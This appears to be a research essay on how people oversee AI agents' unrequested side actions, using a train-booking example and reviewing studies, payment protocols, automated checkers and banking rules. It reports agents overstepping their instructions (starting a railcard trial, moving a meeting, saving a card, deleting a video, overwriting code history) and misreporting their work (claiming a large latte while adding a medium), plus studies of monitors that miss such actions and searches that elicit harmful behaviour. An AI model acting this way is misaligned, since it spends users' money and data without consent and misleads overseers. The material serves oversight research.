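Even a perfect set of receipts might leave the user unaware of the railcard. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) explains that, for messages between agents, a verified receipt authenticates the receiver's statement but does not establish that any person read or understood it. Similarly, Muse's audit trail did not warn Robb on the evening of the pickup.

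Investigating and noticing also call for different displays. Someone investigating a disputed purchase wants exact inputs, times and signatures, and may spend an hour on them. Someone glancing at a phone after booking a train needs to see the railcard within a few seconds. Extra detail helps the investigator but gives the other person more to search through, and people may do worse as traces grow longer.

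Supporters can argue that a full record is worth having because other people and software can use it, even if critics are right that most records will go unread by users, as many bank statements may. A program could scan the record for anything that renews and alert the user before a trial ends. A relative or consumer adviser could go through it with a user who has found an unexpected charge.

Records also matter in disputes over money. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence by what it can support. The agent's own record shows only that the agent reported seeing certain terms. A payment processor's record is evidence of the payment's amount, merchant, time and status. A checkout signed by the merchant, which Google's protocol for agent payments requires, shows that the merchant committed to the stated terms. The researchers saw no signed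 offer before the point of purchase on the websites of the four large merchants they assessed, so an agent deciding whether to buy would have had only its own record of the terms.

A signed checkout could even count against the user, since it shows that an authorised agent accepted the terms. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that such signatures do not show that the purchase matched what the person asked for. To contest the railcard, the user would also need a record of what they had authorised. In Zhao's example, company policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment through a separate authorisation server, which records the recipient and the file. One email breaks the policy because it has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no matching entry on the server. Similarly, an authorisation for a train ticket under £60, stored outside the agent's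 control, would help to show that a subscription went beyond it.

Refunds and disputes still begin with someone noticing a problem. Alerts don't, but somebody has to decide which receipts should trigger one, which again requires foreseeing side actions. This is less of a problem than it is with previews, because if a new kind of side action is discovered next month, software can search last month's records for it, whereas it will be too late to show a preview that the designers left out.

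The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Article 12 obliges high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products, according to Zhao. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use, and Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about what an agent did.

A complete record of a personal agent's activity also creates a privacy risk, because it would bring together the user's addresses, appointments, purchases and messages in one place. Sello encrypts its receipts, but its public log still reveals which service signed each one. Zhang suggests encrypting log entries so that destroying a key makes them unreadable, though PunkGo does not yet do this. Zhao recommends that independent records keep only the fields needed for a given check. That is sensible for a company testing one policy, but it requires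 someone to decide beforehand what will matter, and a full record was supposed to avoid that decision.

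## The case for a short report built around the request

Supporters of a short report accept that someone has to decide what matters enough to include, a decision that a full record is meant to avoid. They argue that a user who has just booked a train will look at the outcome for only a few seconds, however much the software has stored, so the report should focus on the differences between what the user asked for and what the agent did.

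The strongest argument for a short report is that it gives software and users the tasks each does better. Software can readily search forty steps and find a railcard trial that a user could easily miss, but only the user knows what they meant by the request and whether they wanted the trial. The report therefore quotes the request, lists whatever falls outside it, and puts everything else behind a link, so the user has only a few items to judge.

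### How much of a run is worth reading

Most of what an agent does doesn't help a user check its answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and labelled the steps a person would need to see to check the final answer. The average run had about 12 steps, and only 3 of them were needed. The others were mostly page loading, scrolling, dead ends and repeated attempts. The paper also presents a tool that finds the pages behind the answer and lets the user open them with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In a test with 14 people, the tool significantly reduced the time and effort that checking took.

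However, their way of shortening a run would remove most side actions. They counted a step as evidence only if it helped show how the agent reached its answer, and saving a payment card does not help show that the ticket is the right one. To show side actions, a report needs nearly the opposite filter, one that keeps the steps the request does not explain.

Length also affects whether people check at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more in checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It also warns that nearly all such evidence comes from people reviewing single suggestions, before agents carried out long tasks alone. Showing more of an agent's steps can even make its behaviour harder to understand, according to earlier research cited in *From Review to Reuse* (2026).

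### Watching the agent live

Few people avoid reading a long record by watching the agent work instead, and those who do watch still miss things. Eleven of the 12 people in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) said they switched to other work while an agent was running. One participant who watched for the end of a run reported missing it "all the time".

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), 14 people designed agents and ran them on a coffee chain's website, using a real account. The participants paid close attention because they were testing their own designs, but seven missed quick actions such as adding an item to the cart and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One did not realise the agent had added four croissants, and another reached the checkout expecting one item and found four.

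The display was part of the problem because the web page and the agent's messages were side by side and both kept changing. Seven participants had to pause the agent to keep up, and one gave up reading the messages. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports the same difficulty with a similar split screen, where eight participants switched back and forth and often missed actions. Reading only the messages would not have been safe either, because they could be wrong. When one of Liang's participants asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium and wrote that it had added a large.

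The croissants are closer to a side action than most errors in this literature, and these users missed them while looking at the screen. The user who overlooked the croissants had turned off the markers that show where the agent is about to click, so a better live display might have helped.

### What users of a long trace missed

The most detailed evidence on how to present an agent's finished run comes from Microsoft Research. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

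In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The simplest task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, and only one of nine completed attempts went wrong. The user in that attempt had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The trace listed three items in the cart and the user believed it, but the cart contained two. A second task, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, went wrong in five of ten attempts.

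The third task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, although residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

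These failure rates depend on both the agent and the user, so a better agent would lower them even if people noticed no more than before. The estimated price is better evidence of what people notice, because it was in the trace and affected the answer, yet half of the people concerned did not see it. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several looked only at the final result unless something in it seemed odd.

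### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation display gave a brief written account with phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed requirements and assumptions instead of describing the process.

A requirement is a condition that must be true for the result to be correct, and software can often list these before the run starts. For the Leeds trip, the requirements are the destination, the day and a price under £60. An assumption is a choice the agent made during the run that affected the result and was hard to predict, such as taking the 9:15 instead of the 10:15. In the aquarium task, the agent could have listed as an assumption that the family did not live in Washington.

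Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. With each display they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

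The first column is based on only 23 judgements per display, so its support for lists of requirements is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the requirements may have been easier to find. People spent longer with the requirements display and opened the full trace more often, eight times against four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the display's advantage may have come from this extra checking, which a user in a hurry would skip.

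Participants especially liked the list of assumptions, and two participants used it to find errors. But some felt lost without the sequence of events. One said the context was "very torn apart".

### More confidence without more accuracy

The third study combined the best features of these designs into a new display and compared it with the original trace. The new display kept the trace but added highlights, a short account of the steps the agent took, and a list of requirements and assumptions linked to the evidence for each. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays.

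| Measure | Original trace | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the user identified a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgements, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the user missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

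The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The ranges here are so wide that the new display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

The difference between 73 and 77 per cent is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new display. So the new display reduced false alarms slightly but didn't help participants catch more errors.

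The rise in confidence is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and the calculation treats each error as coming from a different person, although one participant could have missed several. The exact size of the effect is therefore unreliable. Still, a display that leaves people missing just as many errors but feeling more confident about them would be worse than the long trace for anything they could have checked again.

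The test may have understated any advantage of the new display, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Why sensible steps and green ticks reassure people

In the second study, six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". This way of judging an answer tests only the plan, and agents often fail while carrying out a good plan. Searching the official website and comparing prices is the right way to plan a visit to an aquarium, but the total will still be wrong if the agent guesses one of the prices. A summary makes such mistakes harder to notice because it keeps the sensible outline and removes the details that would reveal them.

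Showing evidence had a similar effect. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer partly by citing the supporting material on the screen, and some of the participants had not opened all of it.

A green tick goes further, because it implies that someone has already checked the work. In these studies, the researchers based the ticks on the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" with the check mark. Another concluded that the result was correct because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, although a requirement can make sense without the agent having met it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence, though they did not test the display without them.

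Reviewing every step does not guarantee protection against this. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an agent that paused after each step to explain its changes with one that gave only a summary at the end. The 16 participants gave fuller explanations of what the step-by-step agent had done. But the number of problems found per session rose only from 1.75 to 2.12, and task success was nearly the same (0.53 and 0.50). One participant said they trusted the step-by-step agent more, so they felt less need to check thoroughly.

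### Right answers with something extra

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies judged whether an answer was correct, but not whether the agent had done anything else. The second and third studies also used questions that an agent can answer by looking things up. In the Leeds example, the answer is correct because the ticket is for the right city and day and costs less than £60. All three requirements would rightly have a green tick, but a user could check every one without noticing that the agent had also bought a railcard.

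This makes it hard to say what the studies imply for side actions. A list of requirements might do harm by directing attention to what the agent got right. A list of assumptions is more promising because it contains choices the user did not make, but it covers only those that affect the answer. It might include the railcard, which lowered the fare, but would leave out the saved card, which had no effect on the ticket. A report of side actions therefore needs a third list, of things the agent changed or disclosed that the request didn't call for.

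*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that could produce such a list. The model receives the user's exact words, every step of the run, each call that could have changed the user's accounts, and a list of what had changed by the end. For each of those calls, it must quote the words that led to it and identify who wrote them, or record that the run contains no request for it. An action counts as authorised only if the user's own words or a rule in the instructions allow it. For the railcard, the model might quote an offer on the seller's page, which the user didn't write, and would then have to state what the difference cost the user. The instructions are for reviewing runs rather than for showing users what happened, but the answers would supply most of what a short report needs.

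### Reporting to a user who is busy

People often hand over a task to free themselves for other work, which then competes with the agent's report for their attention. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 people who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers told the agent to add two random errors to each column. Participants lost 12 points for each wrong entry and earned 3 for each correct one, so they had good reason to check.

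Participants tried three ways of following the agent. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added a small panel with a text summary that stayed visible beside the arithmetic. The third, Sidekick, added a picture of the agent's screen to the panel and changed its colour as problems built up. Sidekick also replayed what the agent had done, with a spoken summary, when the user came back to the spreadsheet.

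The spreadsheets contained an average of 2.51 errors with the chat window, 2.32 with the text panel and 1.31 with Sidekick. Participants did not check the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick, and their arithmetic did not get worse. This is better evidence for short reports than the Magentic-UI studies provide, because people corrected more mistakes with about the same attention. But Sidekick added several features at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

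The text panel did hardly any better than the chat window. One participant said that its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". The green ticks had a similar effect. Sidekick's colours could also mislead people about side actions. Its software compares screenshots from before and after each action, and checks whether the result matches the request or the agent's aim at that point. The panel turns yellow only after more than three failures in a row. If an agent set out to start a railcard trial and succeeded, the panel would stay green.

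Sidekick reported on one agent, but many people now run several. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 people who run several coding agents at once. Ten of them arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, and some made the windows so small that they easily missed details. Participants also often missed updates when they looked away, even briefly. For such users, Chang and colleagues propose a single combined summary for all the agents. For agents that produce a lot of output quickly, they suggest listing first the results with the highest stakes and those most likely to differ from what the user expected. They have not tested either idea, but both fit the argument for putting departures first, since someone with five agents will be even less inclined to read five step-by-step accounts.

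### Two reports of the Leeds trip

Suppose the agent has booked the train and done the four extra things. The fare was £81, and the railcard brought it down to £54. A typical summary, in order of steps, might look like this:

> **Your trip to Leeds**
>
> 1. Compared 14 fares for Thursday ✓
> 2. Activated a railcard offer to qualify for a lower price ✓
> 3. Selected the 9:15 at £54, within your budget ✓
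> 4. Completed the passenger and contact details ✓
> 5. Paid with your card and saved it for faster checkout ✓
> 6. Updated your calendar to fit the journey ✓

A report with departures first could present the same run as follows:

> **You asked:** "Book me a train to Leeds on Thursday for under £60."
>
> **Four things you did not ask for:**
>
> - Started a railcard trial. It is free until 14 May, then costs £35 a year. Your ticket depends on it, so cancel after you travel. *Remind me to cancel*
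> - Moved Thursday's 11:00 meeting with Priya to Friday. Priya has received the new time. *Move it back*
> - Gave the ticket seller your phone number. You cannot undo this.
> - Saved your payment card in the browser. *Delete it*
>
> **Your ticket:** Thursday, 9:15, £54. *Show all steps*

Every line of the first report is true, and the report mentions or alludes to all four side actions. It is also the kind of account that led people in the Magentic-UI studies to approve of a reasonable process. The second report deliberately differs in several ways.

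The short report opens with the user's request in their own words, so they can check the agent's actions against it without relying on memory, which proved unreliable in the choice blindness experiment.

The ticket comes near the end because a user who sees it first has what they came for and may stop reading before reaching the extras. Some users will find this order irritating, so a designer could put the ticket on the first line if the extras stayed on the same screen.

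The first report gives the agent's reason for each action, while the second gives the consequence for the user. "To qualify for a lower price" makes the railcard sound like part of the booking and leaves out the renewal. The user needs the date and the yearly cost to decide whether to let it renew. The reason is still relevant, because the ticket would have exceeded the £60 limit without the railcard, but it should not replace the cost.

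The second report also names things that the first describes only in general phrases. In the first report, "contact details" includes the phone number, and "updated your calendar" refers to the moved meeting. "Paid with your card and saved it" combines a requested action with an unrequested one, so a reader who agrees with the payment may overlook that the card was saved.

The second report has no ticks, because a tick beside the railcard would show only that the agent had started the trial. Where possible, each item has a way to undo the action instead. Designers could also ask users to respond to each item. In the final review of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants saw only the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Answers like these would show designers which extras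 users object to, though people may tire of giving them after every errand.

Finally, the full list of steps is one click away. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted an overview from which they could open the details. A user who doubts the report, or who wants to know why the agent moved the meeting, could open a fuller display such as AgentTrace.

None of these studies tested a report like the second one, and it would be hard to write for less obvious cases, such as a phone number that the booking form required. Listing every item that somebody might question would make the report as tiring to read as the trace, but listing only the clear cases will leave out some that matter to a particular user.

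An omission does more damage in a short report than in a log. A heading that lists four extras implies that there was no fifth, so a user who trusts it has no reason to open the full list. If the software overlooked the saved card, the user would be misled in much the same way as the participants who saw a green tick beside a requirement the agent had not met. The report's value therefore depends on who compiles the list and whether it is accurate.

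## The case for not relying on the user to notice

Even an accurate list of side actions protects only the people who read it, and supporters of the fourth view expect that many users won't. They also worry that the company could then use the disclosure to defend itself. Suppose the report on the Leeds trip mentions the railcard, but the user misses the line and the trial renews at £35. The company can reply that it told the user, who is left with the bill.

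The strongest version of the argument is that the company behind the agent is better placed than the user to prevent harm. A user has a few seconds and sees only what the screen shows. The company chooses the default settings, can check every action as it happens, and can see the same failure across thousands of users. It should therefore take most of the responsibility for preventing harm, by giving agents narrow permissions, checking their actions automatically, making those actions easy to reverse, and paying for the harm when these measures fail. Users would still get disclosures, but their safety would not depend on reading them.

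### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Even experts with time to spare find agents hard to oversee. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. It covers three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it before it starts.

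In one task, agents had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. One agent's figures fell within the accepted range, so the scientists first counted the run as a success. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. Checking the figures would not have revealed this, just as checking the Leeds ticket would not reveal the saved card. The audit found the problem, but it took specialists who knew how the analysis should go and had set aside time to review it. Records can also be very long. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

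Live monitoring adds time pressure, so Passi and Singh recommend showing a few revealing cues instead of everything the agent does. The laboratory's lead researcher used one such cue, a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when the fly walks. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that confuses them attaches every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot still looks plausible. A cue helps with the failures its designer anticipated, and side actions are often failures that nobody anticipated. The laboratory mostly reviewed finished runs, so its experience is better evidence about cues than about watching agents live.

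Steering means setting limits and giving instructions in advance. The scientists disagreed about how much to tell the agent. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to work out the method itself, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. A detailed prompt cost more to run and left the agent so little to decide that success proved less. Someone booking a train has a similar problem, because a short request leaves room for the agent to add a railcard, while writing a request that rules out every extra could take longer than buying the ticket.

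Passi and Singh warn that users risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. They still consider users necessary, but want builders to provide usable controls and records, and employers to give staff the time, training and authority to stop an agent. Someone using Muse at home has no employer to provide these things, which strengthens the case for putting the work on the company. But the study covers scientists checking methods, and the failures it describes were mostly errors in the requested task, so it is only indirect evidence about consumers and side actions.

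### Approving messages that reveal too much

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States. Each participant imagined one of six situations, such as replying to a friend who wanted help with a job opening, and wrote the message. They then read an agent's version and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good. The agent's message always disclosed something sensitive, which in the job example was another candidate's traumatic experience.

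The researchers mentioned privacy only after participants had chosen. They then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful disclosing each one would be, which let them judge each choice by the participant's own standards.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful details disclosed in participants' own drafts | 15.7% |
| Harmful details disclosed after the choice, counting only a clear preference for the agent's version | 38.4% |
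| The same, also counting "both look good" | 55.0% |
| Participants who preferred the agent's version or thought both were good | 48.0% |
| Participants who spotted the leak and rejected the agent's version because of it | 28.3% |

Some of the other participants also rejected the agent's version, but mainly for reasons such as its tone, so they avoided the leak more or less by luck.

These results are from 2024, and the messages came from models as old as GPT-3.5. The researchers also chose messages that leaked, so the survey can't show how often current agents leak information. It is more useful as evidence about readers. Even so, people may take more care with their own secrets than with invented ones, and a detail may seem more harmful once a researcher has pointed it out. But participants had just written the message themselves, which probably made them think about it more than a user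 glancing at a draft would.

The later experiment that Anthropic commissioned compared 1,053 testers with the company's automated check, called auto mode. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Software might do less well with a free railcard trial, which is harder to recognise as unwanted than those blatant commands.

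### Limits set before the run

The simplest automatic check compares each action with a stated scope, a list of what the agent may use or change. For the Leeds trip, the agent might have permission to use the ticket seller's site, read the calendar without changing it, and make one payment of up to £60. The calendar service would then refuse to move the meeting, whether or not the user was paying attention.

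A scope works less well for choices that use the same resources as the task. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. The open standard described in the article records the terms an agent accepts and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them, so those choices go back to being previewed.

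Designers can be more permissive when actions are easy to reverse. Auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers can review the changes in their version history. Most people have no such history for their subscriptions, and an undo button helps only if they know there is something to undo. Software could reverse some actions by default, such as by cancelling the railcard trial the day before renewal unless the user chose to keep it, but it could not take back the phone number.

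### Signed purchase mandates

A purchase mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the payment. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without the user present works as follows:

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts "open" mandates, which set limits for a purchase it has yet to find.
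2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model, shows the user these limits and obtains approval.
3. The agent puts together a purchase, and the merchant signs a description of the basket.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket and sends them with the open ones.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the limits in the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies check the payment against those in the Payment Mandate. These checks also run in ordinary code, and a failed check stops the purchase.

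If the user is present, they approve the finished basket instead.

A Payment Mandate can limit the amount, the payee, the card, the date, and repeat payments, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. The Leeds user could set a maximum of £60 and name the ticket seller as the only payee, which would block a payment to a separate railcard company. But if the ticket seller added a free trial to the same basket, the total would still be £54 and the Payment Mandate would allow it. Only a Checkout Mandate that restricted the basket to a train ticket could stop the trial. Neither mandate would cover the meeting, the phone number or the saved card, because none of those is a purchase.

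The first step is the weakest, because AP2 does not specify how the agent should interpret the request. An agent that considered a railcard helpful could draft a mandate that allowed one, and the user would have to notice this on the approval screen. Mandates still have an advantage over ordinary previews, because a narrow mandate keeps limiting the agent after the user has stopped paying attention.

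### A second model as judge

Another language model can judge actions that fixed rules don't cover. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built such a checker, called DeAction. It accepts an action that serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task. A quick first check lets obviously acceptable steps through. For the rest, the model looks for deceptive instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares them with the request. If it rejects the action, it gives a reason and the agent tries again.

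The researchers tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that people had labelled, of which 1,000 were unwanted. In one run, the user had asked for the subtitles from a video. The agent extracted them and then deleted the original video as if tidying up. The researchers had inserted this deletion to create a realistic side action. The best version of DeAction caught 76.8 per cent of the unwanted actions, and 89.9 per cent of the actions it flagged were unwanted. It caught 90 per cent of actions prompted by malicious instructions, but only 74 per cent of harmful actions that the agent came up with itself. The second figure is more relevant to side actions.

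In Anthropic's published tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. Auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive excuse cannot influence it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user's request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, did not clearly permit Claude to overwrite the project's history. Robb's case involved a similar confusion between permission to answer buyers and permission to invite one over. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent, and it may be far higher when permissions are ambiguous. besthub.dev's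 *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test built around such cases, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent.

### How many alerts would be right

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if unwanted actions are rare. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them unwanted, a checker that catches 90 per cent of the unwanted actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

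| | Unwanted actions | Other actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alerts, or 31 per cent, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are unwanted, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of other actions that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

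When *p*, the share of actions the user did not ask for, is small, the false alarm rate *f* matters most because it applies to nearly all the actions. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent increases the share of alerts that are correct only from 31 to 32 per cent, while halving *f* increases it to 48 per cent.

When DeAction flagged an action, it was right 90 per cent of the time in a test where 44 per cent of actions were unwanted, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of acceptable actions. But if only 1 per cent of actions were unwanted, it would raise roughly 750 alerts per 10,000 actions, and only about 10 per cent of them would be right. Auto mode's published rates would give about 123 alerts, two thirds of them right. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and better agents would take fewer unwanted actions, so a smaller share of alerts would be right. If only 0.1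 per cent of actions were unwanted, the checker in the table would raise 209 alerts, of which 9 would be right.

The checker reduced 10,000 actions to 288 and missed only 10 of the unwanted ones, so it is a good first filter for a report or a slower check. But someone who received 288 alerts, most of them mistaken, might well stop reading them. Alerts can go to the agent instead. When auto mode blocks an action, it notifies the agent, which usually either finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. When the agent finds another way, a false alarm causes a retry instead of interrupting the user. This suits actions that have a harmless alternative, but the railcard may have been the only way to get the fare below £60, and the user should make that choice.

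### Who pays when the checks fail

Supporters of this view would also make companies pay for harm their agents cause, giving those companies a reason to prevent side actions that users overlook. Google, by contrast, holds users responsible for what its Chrome agent buys. Assigning responsibility fairly requires evidence of what the user authorised, which banks often lack. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper approved.

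The payments industry is working on better evidence of what users authorise. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, Google and Mastercard have also given the alliance AP2 and a related system for proving a user's intent. But better evidence doesn't settle who should pay when an agent buys something the user did not approve. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls AP2 "no help" in that situation, and the protocol leaves the handling of disputes to others.

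Liability also relies on users noticing. A company is unlikely to pay compensation for a saved card or a shared phone number that nobody complains about, unless a regulator or auditor looks for such cases.

### What only the user knows

The main objection to leaving all this to software is that only the user knows some of what they wanted. A second model can read the request, but two people could type the same words and feel differently about having a meeting moved. Ning and colleagues' annotators agreed closely with one another when labelling actions, but they were judging other people's tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the users would have agreed with them.

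Participants in the privacy survey had this kind of disagreement over which details were harmful to disclose. On average, they worried less about posting professional information or information about other people on social media than about revealing information about themselves. Their drafts included 26.5 per cent of the details that are sensitive under general privacy norms, but only 15.7 per cent of those they personally considered harmful. A checker built on general norms would therefore flag some messages that the sender was happy with.

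Asking users to write more detailed requests would not solve the problem. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody could list every constraint and expectation behind a request, and that having to do so would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language. The researchers made small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of ordinary computer tasks, searching for versions that led agents to cause harm. In one case, an agent asked to set up a single restricted account changed the login rules for the whole computer. In one set of tasks, the search provoked harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small 2025 model, in up to 72.5 per cent of the starting points. Because the researchers were looking for failures, this is not a rate for everyday use, but it shows that agents can do serious unrequested things without any malicious instruction.

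Software can still leave the user much less to judge. For the Leeds trip, it could keep the calendar read-only, refuse to save the card, and set any trial to cancel before it renewed. The user would then only have to decide whether a railcard trial is an acceptable way to bring an £81 fare under £60, and whether the ticket seller may have their phone number.

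## Do people act on statements, summaries and alerts? Evidence from banking

Long before people used AI agents, banks were sending customers a record of every payment and relying on them to spot the ones they did not make. Banks also hold months of data on what each customer did next, so researchers can test whether a disclosure changed behaviour in ordinary life, which a short laboratory study of agents cannot do.

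### How the law makes the customer a detector

In the United States, the rules for cheques come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations. Under New Mexico's version, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration* (2018), a customer who receives a statement must examine it with "reasonable promptness" and report any forged signature or altered cheque. Customers who don't can lose their claim to the money. If the same person forges more cheques, the bank need not refund those it paid after the customer had a reasonable time, at most 30 days, to check the statement. If the bank's own carelessness contributed substantially to the loss, the bank and the customer share it. After one year the customer has no claim for the forgery, however careless the bank was. According to the official comments, a prompt report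 allows the bank to stop the next forgery.

A bank statement need only list each cheque's number, amount and date of payment. According to the comments, customers would normally want to know who received the money, but the banks' computers could not read the payee's name. Customers who had kept a note of each cheque could still match the entries, while others might not be able to. Most users of agents are like the customers who kept no notes, because their only record of the run is the one the software gives them.

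One New Mexico case, *Associated Home & RV Sales v. Bank of Belen*, shows how this duty can fail. An employee who helped with a company's bookkeeping forged 211 cheques over 18 months. The bank gave the monthly statements, with copies of the cheques, directly to that employee. Senior officers reviewed the statements afterwards, but the company did not report the forgeries until 18 months after the first statement that contained one. The court held that the one-year limit ran separately from each statement, so the company could pursue only the more recent forgeries. An agent that summarises its own run is in much the same position as that employee, although it may leave something out without being dishonest.

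Regulation E, a federal rule, covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Banks must make receipts available at cash machines and other electronic terminals, except for transfers of $15 or less. They must also send a statement for every month in which an electronic transfer occurs, and at least once a quarter. How much a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report it, according to eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

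| When the customer reports a missing card | The most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that it is missing | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for transfers up to that point, and everything taken between then and the report |

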